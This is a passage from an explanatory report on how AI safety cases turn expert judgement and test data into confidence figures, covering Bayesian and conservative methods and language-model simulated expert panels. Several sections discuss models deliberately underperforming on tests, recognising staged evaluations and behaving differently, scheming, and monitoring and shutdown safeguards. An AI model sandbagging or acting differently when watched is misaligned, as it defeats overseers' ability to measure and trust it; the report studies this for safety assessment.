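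Dividing a large step of reasoning into smaller ones can have the same effect, but doesn't always. For critical aircraft software, the DO-178C standard requires developers to check the code against detailed requirements, and the detailed requirements against high-level ones. For less critical software, they may check the code directly against the high-level requirements. Suppose experts are 80% confident in the single large step. If they are 95% confident in each of the two smaller steps, the product rises to 90%. If they are 85% confident in each, perhaps because they usually give numbers like that, it falls to 72%. The extra detail helps only if the experts become more confident as the steps become easier to justify.

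Assurance 2.0 lets an assessor multiply the calculated confidence by a factor, f, which can reflect doubt about the reasoning itself. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, a sub-claim at 80%, a side-claim at 90% and a factor of 0.95 give a confidence of 68.4%. The factor can also be greater than 1, to credit an argument made in smaller, better-justified steps.

There is no formula for choosing f, and several modest corrections can have a large combined effect. A factor of 1.2 at each of the four steps in the fragment would raise the result from 0.17 to 0.36. Reaching 0.95 would take a combined factor of about 5.5, and a developer eager to release its model would have a motive to look for reasons to apply it. Barrett and colleagues call these adjustments ad hoc and subjective, and suggest a defined procedure, limits on their use, or at least a written justification. Another option is to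 ask the panel directly how confident it is in the parent claim and publish that answer next to the calculated one. Readers could then see how much of the final confidence came from the correction.

### Choosing a formula to fit the argument

In December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending either rule for general use. They had found that both give very low confidence in the top claim and are largely indifferent to the shape of the argument. They now choose a formula according to why the argument has several sub-claims. Their comparison uses three sub-claims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%:

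| Relation between the sub-claims | Formula | Confidence in parent claim |
|---|---|---|
| All are needed, and their dependence is unknown | Sum of doubts | 55% |
| All are needed, and they are independent | Product | 61% |
| Each covers a separate case of equal weight | Average | 85% |
| Each supports the whole claim, but their support overlaps completely | Highest value | 90% |
| Each supports the whole claim independently | Product of doubts | 99.7% |

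The same three expert estimates can therefore give an overall confidence anywhere from 55% to 99.7%, depending on how the analyst describes the argument. That description is also an expert judgement, and an error in it could matter more than an error in any of the estimates.

The average is the easiest formula to misuse. It suits a claim about whichever of several cases arises. For example, if 60% of the risk comes from one hazard, 30% from a second and 10% from everything else, and confidence in the safeguards for each is 90%, 95% and 80%, the weighted average is 90.5%. But the top claim in the cyber template requires both that the model gives attackers no extra help with conventional attacks and that it poses no risk of novel ones. Confidence that both are true can't be higher than confidence in the more doubtful one, but an average of the two usually is.

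### A second argument for the same claim

Engineers often make a system more reliable by adding a second component of a different design, so that the system works if either component does. *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) applies this idea to arguments about software. A two-legged argument supports one claim in two separate ways, such as by testing a program and by proving mathematically that it meets its specification. The paper uses a Bayesian network of an idealised example to study whether, as one might expect, two legs give more confidence than either alone.

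If the two legs are independent, the claim is left without support only when both fail, so the remaining doubt is the product of the doubt in each. With 95% confidence from one leg and 90% from the other, the remaining doubt is 5% × 10%, or 0.5%. Adding a leg therefore raises confidence in the claim, whereas adding a necessary sub-claim lowers it.

Shared assumptions can remove most of the gain from adding a second leg. Suppose a case that a model cannot help hackers has one leg based on capture-the-flag tests and another based on an uplift study with volunteers. Both would mislead the developer if the model was deliberately underperforming. If this possibility accounts for 4 percentage points of the doubt about each leg and the rest is independent, the combined doubt is about 4.1%. That is eight times the 0.5% for independent legs and not much better than the 5% for the stronger leg alone.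 Adding a third or fourth leg with the same weakness could not bring the doubt below 4%.

Such links are easy to overlook. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a test procedure in which engineers use the same specification to build the software and to decide which results are correct. An error in the specification can produce both faulty software and tests that the software passes. With their invented probabilities, faulty software passes 33% of the time. If the engineers first confirm that the specification is easy to test against, this falls to 13%.

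Bloomfield and Rushby allow for doubt about independence by multiplying the combined confidence by confidence in a side-claim. In their example, the legs give 95% and 90%, and the assessor is 90% confident that they are diverse and independent enough. The result is 99.5% × 90%, or about 89.5%, which is lower than the 95% from the first leg alone. This is too low, because the stronger leg would still support the claim if the two overlapped. If there were a 10% chance that they overlapped completely, confidence would be 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

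A second leg also raises confidence only in the claim it supports. In the shutdown fragment, a second, independent way of detecting attacks, also with a confidence of 0.6, would raise confidence in detection to 0.84. The overall product would rise only from 0.17 to 0.24, because confidence in the other six components would stay the same.

### Evidence that the calculations work

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined 12 methods of this general kind for NASA. Most proponents had offered a worked example with a plausible answer but no controlled experiment or historical study. When Graydon and Holloway modified the examples, nine of the methods gave implausible answers.

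In one example, a system's safety argument depended on a complete list of hazards. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence in the list from 99.9% to 0.01%, confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. In another example, a parent claim had two sub-claims with confidences of 95% and 50%, which average 72.5%. Replacing the stronger sub-claim with ten smaller ones, each at 95%, raised the average to 90.9%. A developer could therefore hide a weak claim among many strong ones.

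Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method avoids these results. They say reviewers would reject an argument whose hazard list is almost certainly incomplete before calculating anything, and the formula would give a confidence of 0.009% anyway. They consider the second example contrived, because a tenth of the evidence should justify less confidence than all of it. That is reasonable, but it relies on experts lowering their estimates when someone divides the evidence into smaller pieces.

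This reply addresses the odd results better than the lack of validation. A formula can behave sensibly in every test case and still produce numbers that don't match how often safety claims turn out to be true. Graydon and Holloway concluded that such methods need further validation before anyone recommends them as part of the basis for putting a critical system into service. Validating the newer formulas would require past safety cases, confidence figures that assessors produced without knowing the outcomes, and a record of which claims later failed.

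### What practitioners do instead

The 19 practitioners in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* mostly relied on people reading the argument. All 19 used some form of review, 12 used defeaters and nine used checklists. Only two used a quantitative method on a real system.

Looking for defeaters has uncovered problems in practice. One participant's organisation had written safety cases for several releases of a product before it first tried listing reasons for doubt. It then found about 25 problems it had missed, roughly 12 of them hard to fix. But participants said it is unclear when to stop looking for defeaters, and one thought engineers put too much trust in peer review.

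Participants had practical objections to numbers as well. They didn't know whether a confidence of 0.82 was enough to deploy a system, or what to do when two assessors gave very different figures. Some methods also need many inputs. One requires four numbers for every leaf and three for every parent claim, and an industrial case can have around 500 nodes.

Of the 13 participants with a negative view of quantitative methods, 11 knew of the methods but had never used them on a real system. Neither of the two people who had used one was clearly against them. So although the interviews are good evidence that the methods are unpopular, they only weakly support the claim that the methods fail in use. The researchers also recruited participants through their own professional contacts.

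### Using the numbers to find the largest doubts

Barrett and colleagues accept that the absolute figures mean little but defend them as a way to make comparisons. Their fragment has two defeaters: a doubt about whether monitoring would detect attacks in time, and the evidence that staff would not follow the emergency protocol. They suppose that refuting the first would raise confidence in the detection claim from 0.6 to 0.85, and that refuting the second would raise confidence in the shutdown claim from 0.8 to 0.9. Overall confidence would rise from 0.17 to 0.25 if the first were refuted, but only to 0.20 if the second were, so the developer should investigate monitoring first, other things being equal. They would also consider how much work each investigation needs and how likely each doubt is to be justified.

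This comparison is more reliable than the total because errors in the experts' other estimates would not change the ranking. Under the product rule, raising one component from 0.6 to 0.85 multiplies the result by 1.42 whatever the other six values are, and raising another from 0.8 to 0.9 multiplies it by 1.13. The sum of doubts gives the same ranking if the analyst compares total doubt, which falls from 150% to 125% with the first change and to 140% with the second. The confidence figure would stay at zero in both cases.

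The comparison can still go wrong if different experts judge different components. A cautious specialist in monitoring and a confident specialist in emergency procedures could make monitoring look like the weak point when it is not. Having the same panel judge every component or adjusting for each expert's record on seed questions would reduce this problem. Neither step would make it safe to compare the totals of two separate safety cases, because those also depend on how many assumptions each developer chose to write down.

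## Updating expert judgement with test data

Once a developer has found the most doubtful claim in its safety case, it will usually run more tests on that claim. It then has both expert judgement and test results for the same quantity. Bayes' rule combines them by using the test results to update the experts' earlier belief (the prior) to a new one (the posterior). The safeguards sketch by Clymer and colleagues doesn't need this step, because it takes different inputs from different sources.

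### How many trials a judgement is worth

Suppose a panel expects a model to fail a task 1% of the time and is 95% sure the rate is below 3%. A beta distribution with parameters 1 and 99 fits both statements. The parameters work like counts of failures and successes, so the panel's judgement has the same weight as 100 trials with one failure.

Updating is then a matter of addition. If the prior is Beta(a, b) and the model fails k times in n new trials, the posterior is Beta(a + k, b + n − k), and the expected failure rate is

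(a + k)/(a + b + n).

The updated estimate is a weighted average of the panel's estimate and the observed rate. In the example, the panel's estimate still has 80% of the weight after 25 new trials, half after 100, and about 3% after 3,000.

The narrower the panel's range, the more test data its judgement is equivalent to. In Active Site's laboratory trial, the median forecaster expected 27% of the novices with language models to succeed, and about four out of 77 did. If the forecasters' 90% range had been roughly 8% to 51%, their judgement would have counted as much as data from ten participants, and the updated estimate would be 7.7%. With a range of 20% to 34%, it would have counted as much as data from 100 participants, and the updated estimate would be 17.5%.

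Overconfident experts therefore get too much weight. Halving the width of a range makes the judgement count for about four times as many trials. If a panel's answers to seed questions show that its ranges are too narrow, the analyst should widen them before updating on the test data.

Published priors vary widely in strength. *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (2026) uses a prior worth two trials, which has 6% of the weight after 31 results. *A Bayesian Network-Driven Zero Trust Model for Cyber Risk Quantification* (2026) derives a Beta(161, 341) prior from industry data. This prior is worth 502 trials, so 50 new observations would get 9% of the weight.

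### When no trial fails

The prior usually stops mattering with enough data, but this is less true when the data contain no failures. Suppose a second panel expects a 10% failure rate, with a prior of Beta(10, 90).

| Test result | First panel's expected rate | Second panel's expected rate |
|---|---|---|
| No tests yet | 1% | 10% |
| 30 failures in 3,000 trials | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| No failures in 3,000 trials | 0.03% | 0.3% |

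The panels' estimates nearly agree when failures occur, but when none occur they still differ by a factor of ten, even after three million trials. This is because with k = 0 the numerator is just a, which comes entirely from the panel.

A clean record shows which panel predicted better. 100 clean trials are about 680 times as likely under the first panel's prior as under the second's. An analyst who started with equal confidence in the two panels would afterwards give the second a weight of 0.15%. This is a reason to keep two clusters of experts as separate priors rather than merging them into one curve.

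A modest number of tests with no harmful answers provides little evidence about rare harms. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a benchmark of 520 harmful prompts. Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that a model gives harmful answers to 1% of such prompts or to 0.5%. If all 520 answers are harmless, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to 7%. If the two candidate rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, it falls only to about 43%.

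A more discriminating test helps much faster than more prompts would. Kaur's example is a red-team campaign that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One unsuccessful campaign of this kind provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts in the 0.1% case.

### Stating only one belief

The first panel gave two numbers, and the rest of its stated belief came from the choice of a beta distribution. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn that conclusions can depend heavily on such unstated assumptions when failures are rare or absent. They use conservative Bayesian inference, which researchers developed for nuclear software and later applied to autonomous vehicles. In this method, the expert states only a belief they can defend, such as 95% confidence that a failure rate is below some bound. The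 analyst then uses the prior that gives the most pessimistic conclusion while remaining consistent with that belief.

Engineers were already reasoning informally this way. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes the licensing of the British nuclear power station Sizewell B in the early 1990s. Its main protection software was supposed to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but experts couldn't agree that the evidence was strong enough. Regulators eventually accepted a claim of one in 1,000. At one stage, the argument seemed to be that anyone reasonably confident of the stronger claim could treat the weaker one as true.

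In *Confidence*, Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) worked out when that argument holds. Let x be the expert's doubt that the failure rate is below a bound y.

1. With probability 1 − x, the rate is at most y. This contributes at most (1 − x)y to the expected rate.
2. With probability x, the rate is above y. It can't exceed 1, so this contributes at most x.
3. The expected rate is therefore at most (1 − x)y + x, or x + y − xy.

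The worst prior puts probability 1 − x exactly at y and gives the remaining x to a system that always fails.

Under the formula, an expert must be 99.91% confident that the rate is one in 10,000 to justify a claim of one in 1,000. The worst-case expected rate can never be lower than the expert's doubt, x, however small the believed rate, y, is.

The formula can also be much more pessimistic than the experts. Bloomfield and colleagues asked 12 safety experts to judge a safety system, in a process that ended with a Delphi discussion. Three gave the system a very high failure rate. The others were about 90% confident that the rate was below 1%, and their beliefs implied an expected rate of about 1%. With 10% doubt about a 1% bound, the formula gives a failure rate of 10.9%.

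### How clean trials change the worst case

A system that always fails can't pass a test, so a single clean trial rules out the worst prior above. Bishop and colleagues proved that the new worst prior also has two points, with probability 1 − x at y and x at some higher failure rate z. If z were very high, the tests would probably have exposed it, and if it were close to y, it would make little difference. The worst value of z is in between, and after a large number n of clean trials it is roughly y + 1/n.

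The table shows their results for an expert who is 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.05%. In the last column, the expert also gives a 50% chance that the system has no faults.

| Clean trials | Worst-case expected rate | With a 50% chance of no faults |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.05% | 5.02% |
| 1 | 1.33% | 1.31% |
| 10 | 0.23% | 0.20% |
| 100 | 0.069% | 0.042% |
| 1,000 | 0.052% | 0.019% |

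The middle column never falls below 0.05%, because the expert has said nothing about lower rates. A belief in perfection removes that limit. Such a belief can be reasonable for simple, formally verified software, but would be hard to defend for a frontier model.

The worst prior also depends on what the developer wants to claim. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, emphasise that a prior that is cautious for one claim may not be for another. The table concerns the expected failure rate. Zhao and colleagues instead calculate how many miles without a fatality would give 95% confidence that an autonomous vehicle is at least as safe as human drivers:

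- Classical statistics, which ignores prior beliefs, requires 275 million miles.
- If experts are 90% confident beforehand that the vehicle is 100 times safer than human drivers, the conservative method requires 69 million.
- If they are only 10% confident of that, it requires 476 million.

A strong belief helps much less after an accident. After one fatality, the method requires 3.9 billion miles to show a rate of about four deaths per billion miles, even with the 90% belief. A uniform prior, which treats all failure rates as equally likely, requires 1.15 billion. The 90% belief requires more miles because the fatality conflicts with the expert's expectation of almost none.

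### Doubt about whether the tests are representative

All these calculations assume that the tests resemble real use. Suppose an analyst starts with a uniform prior and the model then completes 3,000 trials without a failure. This leaves a 5% chance that the failure rate is 0.1% or higher. After seeing the tests and results, the panel judges that there is a 5% chance the tests are unrepresentative, in which case the analyst assumes nothing about the real failure rate.

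The evidence supports the claim only if the tests are representative and the rate they measure is below 0.1%. The probability of both is 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%, so the total doubt is 9.75%. Putting x = 9.75% and y = 0.1% into the formula gives a worst-case expected failure rate of about 9.8%.

Doubling the trials to 6,000 reduces the total doubt to about 5.2%. With 30,000 trials it is 5.0%, and no number of trials can reduce it below that. The worst-case expected rate cannot fall below 5.0% either.

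The 9.8% figure is more pessimistic than necessary. Half of it comes from assuming that the model might always fail even if the tests are representative, which the clean record rules out. If the analyst keeps the full posterior for representative tests and assumes the worst only for unrepresentative ones, the expected rate is 0.95 × 0.033% + 0.05 × 100%, or 5.03%, nearly all of which comes from the panel's judgement.

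Experts could lower the figure further by setting an upper limit on the failure rate in the unrepresentative case. If they were sure the model would fail at no more than 10% of real tasks in that case, the expected failure rate would be about 0.5%. Bloomfield and colleagues mention such limits but consider them harder to defend.

### When a clean record increases doubt

The panel in the example judged the tests after seeing the results. The order matters because a probability given beforehand would have to be updated on those results. Suppose the panel had given its 5% probability that the tests were unrepresentative beforehand, and that "unrepresentative" means the tests would show no failures whatever the real failure rate, perhaps because the model detects them and behaves differently. Unrepresentative tests would then be certain to produce 3,000 clean trials, while representative tests,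 with a uniform prior on the failure rate, would have only a one in 3,001 chance of doing so. By Bayes' rule, the clean trials would raise the probability that the tests are unrepresentative from 5% to 99.4%.

That result is extreme because a uniform prior makes a clean record very unlikely. If the experts had given a 90% chance that the model almost never fails, their doubt about the tests would rise only to about 5.5%. An analyst who uses a uniform prior and does not update an earlier judgement about the tests could be far too confident.

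Doubt about whether trials are independent has a similar effect. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), conservative confidence in a system rises as tests without failures accumulate, then falls towards zero, because a very long run without failures can be a sign that the tests keep repeating the same easy case.

Zhao and colleagues consider a vehicle that has driven 69 million miles in one city without a fatality, enough to support the claim of human-level safety there, and then moves to a second city. If experts are 99% confident that it will be at least as safe in the second city, it needs another 19 million fatality-free miles there. If they are 80% confident, it needs 170 million. In what Zhao and colleagues call a "too good to be true" effect, extra miles in the first city reduce this requirement at first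 but eventually increase it, because they make it more likely that the first city was unusually safe.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculated how much a vehicle's winter record could support a claim about summer driving. They assumed 90% confidence that summer was no more dangerous than winter. A thousand clean winter scenarios then provided only as much evidence as about 120 summer ones, and the benefit of adding more winter scenarios levelled off at a limit set by the experts' beliefs. A developer faces a similar problem when it moves a model from its test environment to real users.

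### Evidence about the tests themselves

To lower the 5% floor, a developer needs evidence about how the tests relate to real use. If such evidence cut the panel's doubt about the tests from 5% to 1%, the expected failure rate in the example would fall from about 5% to about 1%. Running ten times as many trials instead would leave it at about 5%.

*Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) compares how often conditions such as weather and road type occur in a set of tests with how often a vehicle is expected to encounter them in use. The result is a range because the conditions of use are uncertain. An AI developer could similarly compare its test prompts with logs of real requests, but the logs might contain few requests from the rare malicious users it worries about most.

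Field data are more direct because they come from real use. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest giving a system a provisional safety rating and raising the rating after a period of operation, provided that the risk analysis includes the greater risk during that period. A limited release of this kind may be acceptable for a chatbot that sometimes gives wrong answers, but it is much harder to justify when a single failure could be catastrophic.

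*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that field records of when a vehicle's software failed can lead to dangerously optimistic claims if they omit the type of failure, even when the analyst tries to use them cautiously. Similarly, a log of a misuse filter's errors should separate harmless requests it blocked from dangerous ones it let through.

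Uplift trials can also reduce doubt about a proxy, but the panel would then have to judge how well the volunteers represent criminals.

The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's Gemini safety case raised doubts that more runs of the same tests could not settle. One counter-argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* is that the company had not ruled out deliberate underperformance, that its situational awareness tests were narrow, and that its stealth tests were less independent than their number suggested. The paper adds that behavioural tests alone can't provide enough assurance for a high-stakes deployment when the model's workings are opaque.

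### Counting evidence twice

Bayes' rule requires data that the prior doesn't already reflect. Suppose a panel started with no view, saw 98 clean trials and arrived at a prior of Beta(1, 99), which has an expected failure rate of 1%. If an analyst then adds those 98 trials as data, they are counted twice, and the expected failure rate falls to 0.5% without any new evidence.

Analysts can easily count the same test results twice with frontier models, because experts can hardly judge these models without looking at test results. The estimates in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, for example, already reflect benchmark scores, so an analyst can't use the same scores to update them.

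The simplest way to avoid counting the same test results twice is to record the panel's estimates before the tests begin. If that is impossible, each expert can list the results they relied on, and the analyst can update only with later ones. Even new runs of a familiar test are only partly new evidence, since they share any flaws in the test's design.

Analysts can also count doubt twice. An expert who distrusts a test may already have given a wide range for that reason. If the analyst then adds a separate 5% for unrepresentative tests, the result is too pessimistic. Analysts should therefore tell experts, in the question, whether to assume that the tests are representative.

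### Use in frontier AI safety cases

The published frontier AI safety case sketches do not appear to use conservative Bayesian inference or update a panel's prior with test results. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) had already described the method for vehicles and suggested that strong prior confidence could reduce the required testing to a feasible amount.

Some recent AI papers propose or use parts of this approach. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends treating expert judgement as a prior and new model evaluations as data. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes setting priors for the safety of an AI system's components and updating them during operation. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) calculates posteriors from repeated answers to the same prompts. On a jailbreak benchmark, it found a 90% probability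 that at least one harmful prompt would get a safe response less than 2% of the time. Running each prompt only once made the model look more reliable than it was.

Analysts usually rely on judgement to account for doubts about the tests. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) gives the example of a component that correctly detected 2,334 of 2,440 cones. The large sample left an uncertainty of only 0.08%, so the method adds further uncertainty to account for doubts about the quality of the dataset.

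Jackson and colleagues still describe combining experiments, historical data and expert estimates in a principled way as an open problem. But a developer could already apply the conservative method where a sketch includes a measured rate. In the scheming sketch by Balesni and colleagues, the model misbehaves in at most 0.1% of staged temptations. If experts saw a 5% chance that the model recognises the staging, and could put no limit on how often such a model would misbehave in real situations, the worst-case expected rate of misbehaviour would be about 5%, or fifty times the measured limit.

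## Language models as the expert panel

Nearly every calculation in a safety case needs numbers from experts, but collecting them is slow and expensive, and experts are hard to recruit. According to *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a two-round study of one ransomware scenario takes weeks or months. SaferAI's nine scenarios need thousands of estimates. Few people know both cybercrime and AI well enough to provide them, and those people have limited time.

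Several groups have therefore put the questions to language models. A simulated panel imitates the Delphi rounds:

1. The analyst starts several copies of a model and gives each one a persona, such as a malware specialist from an antivirus laboratory, along with the question and background material.
2. Each copy returns an estimate and a short reason without seeing the other answers.
3. Another copy acts as mediator and writes an anonymous summary of the answers.
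4. Each copy reads the summary, then revises or repeats its estimate.
5. The analyst pools the final estimates.

One such method is Scalable Delphi. Its designers used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to rerun the Cybench workshop in five minutes for less than $2, and the ransomware study in 11 minutes for about $11. At that price, an analyst could repeat the exercise for every new benchmark.

### Fifty copies of GPT-4o-mini

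Barrett and colleagues were the first to try a simulated panel on a safety case. They ran 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and assigned them 40 general roles, such as technology futurist and macroeconomist. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, high enough to produce varied opinions. They stopped once the standard deviation of the estimates fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds.

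The first test of the panel used 100 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended and all with known answers. The panel was better calibrated than the human forecasters on the site, even though the humans had months of later news to draw on. But the panel's probabilities were less extreme, so it may have been well calibrated without being very informative.

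Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel how likely each of eight defeaters from the cyber template was to hold. They ran the whole procedure ten times.

| Defeater | Mean probability | Standard deviation over ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Threat actors' own datasets undermine the evaluation | 73% | 4 points |
| Cyber risks may outpace monitoring | 71% | 6 |
| Serious attacks may stay undisclosed | 69% | 5 |
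| Combined scores miss real capabilities | 68% | 5 |
| Developers have reasons not to shut a model down | 67% | 6 |
| Evaluators may bias the tasks under pressure | 66% | 4 |
| Developers have limited sight of later enhancements | 62% | 7 |
| Models scheme and get around fine-tuning | 19% | 5 |

Barrett and colleagues expect a developer to resolve most of these doubts as it improves the case, and they want to use the probabilities to help decide which doubt to tackle first. The probabilities are poorly suited to this because seven of them lie within 11 points of each other, and another run could easily rank them differently.

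The wording also makes the models' estimates hard to interpret. The statement that serious attacks *may* stay undisclosed is almost certainly true. The probability that they will stay undisclosed often enough to invalidate the safety case is a different quantity, and the short description doesn't specify how often that would be. A human panel would have had the same difficulty, but a panelist might have pointed it out.

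### Repeatability and accuracy

Barrett and colleagues take the small standard deviations as a sign that the procedure is consistent, and they recommend it as reproducible. It is reproducible, but its results can still be wrong in the same direction every time. Suppose a model's answers to a question average 70% with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the correct answer is 30%. The average of 50 independent answers will have a standard deviation of less than three points, but it will still center on 70%, so adding copies does not reduce the 40-point error.

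The steadiness also depends on the analyst's choices. At a temperature of zero, the copies would have given nearly identical answers. Barrett and colleagues got the 95% ranges around the Metaculus forecasts by treating each forecast as worth ten observations, a number they chose themselves. An outsider can reproduce the result only while OpenAI keeps the same version of the model available.

Another problem is that the pooling method gives less weight to simulated experts who change their answers. Barrett and colleagues weighted each expert by the inverse of the standard deviation of its answers across rounds, because they considered consistent forecasters more credible. If one expert answers 70%, 71% and 70% in three rounds, and another answers 70%, reads a good counter-argument and then answers 40% twice, the first gets 30 times the weight of the second. Pooling their final answers then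 gives 69%, whereas a plain average would give 55%. An expert who never changed its answer would have a standard deviation of zero and an infinite weight.

This weighting rewards stubbornness and works against the purpose of a Delphi study, which repeats the question so that people can learn from one another. Most of the people who changed an answer in the Great Barrier Reef test became more accurate, and this weighting would have counted against them. Cooke's performance weights at least depend on answers to seed questions.

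### Predicting scores that somebody already knows

Scalable Delphi tried to measure accuracy directly. On three cybersecurity benchmarks (Cybench, BountyBench and the much larger CyberGym), the panel predicted the hidden score of one AI system at a time from descriptions and scores of the others. With GPT-5.1 and with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the predictions correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98.

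Some of that correlation is easy to achieve because scores differ widely between kinds of task. BountyBench reports separate scores for detecting, exploiting and patching software flaws. In the published data for ten systems, detection scores run from 0% to 12.5% and patching scores from 25% to 90%. Predicting that each system will match the average of the other nine on the same kind of task gives a correlation of about 0.79 across the 30 scores. The panels did better, but it is fairer to compare their result with 0.79 than with zero.

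Memorized scores do not seem to explain the result. Without seeing any other scores, GPT-5.1 misestimated Cybench scores by 18.9 points on average and Claude Opus 4.1 by 13.4. When the models saw the other scores, their errors fell to 4.5 and 4.9 points. Two of the three benchmarks also appeared after both models' training data ended.

The panel's estimates drew on knowledge of the systems, since accuracy fell sharply when the designers withheld the systems' names and descriptions, leaving only the numbers. One simulated expert then relied on the known scores rising in steps of a few points and filled a gap in the sequence. When given the names, the same expert judged GPT-4o weaker than two Claude models but clearly stronger than o3-mini, and placed its score between theirs.

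The ranges were much worse than the best guesses and contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases. A risk model that draws values from such ranges, as SaferAI's simulation does, would understate the chance of extreme losses.

### Agreement with human panels

Nobody knows the true answers to the questions in a risk model, so SaferAI and Scalable Delphi both compared simulated panels with human ones. On the five Cybench questions, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of Group A, the more worried of the two human groups, by an average of 5.0 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.1's estimates were 12.8 points higher than Group A's. The two human groups differed by 16.6 points.

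GPT-5.1 disagreed with one group less than the humans disagreed among themselves. But if it was within 5.0 points of Group A, it was at least 11.6 points from Group B. The comparison shows which group GPT-5.1 was closer to but not whether that group is right, so it doesn't establish that GPT-5.1 is as good as a human expert.

SaferAI's own simulated panel consisted of five personas, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The prompt told each persona to break the benchmark task into the actions needed to solve it, judge their difficulty, make a first estimate, consider what the chosen range would imply, and then give a final answer. SaferAI dropped the second round after finding that it made little difference, and had one cybersecurity expert check all the results for implausible values.

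The simulated panel's probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower than the humans'. Its members also agreed with one another more than the humans did. As the hypothetical AI became more capable, the human panel's distribution of losses developed a heavier tail of very bad outcomes, while the simulated panel's showed no clear pattern.

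The simulated experts sometimes gave a lower estimate for a harder benchmark task, although the prompt stated that the AI could also solve all the easier ones. This looks like a mistake. SaferAI suggests a more charitable explanation for the difference from the human experts, who saw all the tasks at once and may have felt obliged to raise their estimate for each harder task, as some participants in the Cybench workshop said they had.

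The largest disagreements are between models. The table gives estimates of the number of ransomware gangs, and of attempts per gang per year, if AI could solve the hardest task in the benchmark. SaferAI's row uses most likely values while the other panels' rows use medians, so small differences mean little.

| Source | Gangs | Attempts per gang | Attacks per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without AI | 10 | 200 | 2,000 |
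| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (SaferAI) | 17.7 | 250 | about 4,400 |
| GPT-5.1 | 27 | 310 | about 8,400 |
| Human experts | 30 | 400 | 12,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 175 | 900 | about 158,000 |

Expected annual loss is proportional to the number of attacks, so replacing GPT-5.1 with Claude Opus 4.1 would multiply the expected loss by about 19 even if every other estimate stayed the same. SaferAI suspected from its results that simulated experts tend to give low estimates. That may be true of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it is clearly not true of language models in general.

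The written reasons do not explain the gap. Both Scalable Delphi panels listed the same obstacles for criminals, including law enforcement and a crowded market, and mentioned them about equally often. Given these obstacles, the GPT-5.1 panel estimated the number of gangs at about three times the baseline, and the Claude Opus 4.1 panel at about eighteen times. Across all the ransomware questions, sorting the reasons into 11 types explained only about 2% more of the variation in the estimates than the panel and question alone.

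### The ransom question

Scalable Delphi identifies the cause of one disagreement between the human and simulated panels. The briefing for the ransomware study stated that 30% of victims pay a ransom and that those payments average $550,000. The experts were asked to estimate the average ransom across all successful attacks. The human experts started from $550,000, while four of the five experts in each simulated panel started from about $165,000, which is 30% of $550,000.

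The designers found this by reading the models' reasoning traces, the working that a model produces before its answer. GPT-5.1's final explanations also included the multiplication. Claude Opus 4.1's left it out and mentioned modest increases, so someone who read only those explanations would not have known that the starting figure was different.

When the designers reworded the question to ask explicitly about victims who pay, every simulated expert started within 6% of $550,000. GPT-5.1 then stayed close to the human panel for every level of AI ability.

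The formula for annual loss multiplies the number of successful attacks by the average loss from each. Most victims pay nothing, so the formula should use $165,000, the figure in SaferAI's baseline, rather than the $550,000 that the designers treat as the correct reading. On this view, most of the simulated experts, unlike the humans, had answered the original question, and the new wording produced agreement by changing the question to fit the humans' answer. Using the human estimates in the formula without allowing for the victims who refuse to pay would make the ransom part of the loss more than three times too high.

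The same confusion may have affected SaferAI's comparison. Its simulated experts gave estimates up to 70% lower than the human experts did, and $165,000 is exactly 70% below $550,000. SaferAI doesn't say which quantity showed the largest gap, so this could be a coincidence.

However one interprets it, the episode at the Cybench workshop is the best argument so far for simulated panels. The organisers found out too late that two experts had misread the question. A trial run with a few language models costs a few dollars and can reveal that a question is ambiguous before any human expert sees it.

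### Many personas, one model

In the ransom example, the mediator made matters worse. Its summary to the Claude Opus 4.1 panel gave a mean of $254,000 for the lowest level of AI ability and mentioned that one expert was notably higher. That expert, the only one to start from $550,000, had estimated $575,000. It described itself as an outlier and lowered its estimate to $275,000, which is not sensible on either reading. The equivalent expert in the GPT-5.1 panel kept its estimate and explained that the others were probably mixing the size of the ransom with the chance of payment.

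A good Delphi study should make that second kind of reply more common. More often, the simulated experts' estimates just converged. On one measure, the spread within the Claude Opus 4.1 panel fell from 0.49 to 0.19 between rounds, while the spread among the human experts fell only from 0.73 to 0.55. Because the final spread is too narrow, the designers advise analysts to judge uncertainty from the first round and from the differences between models.

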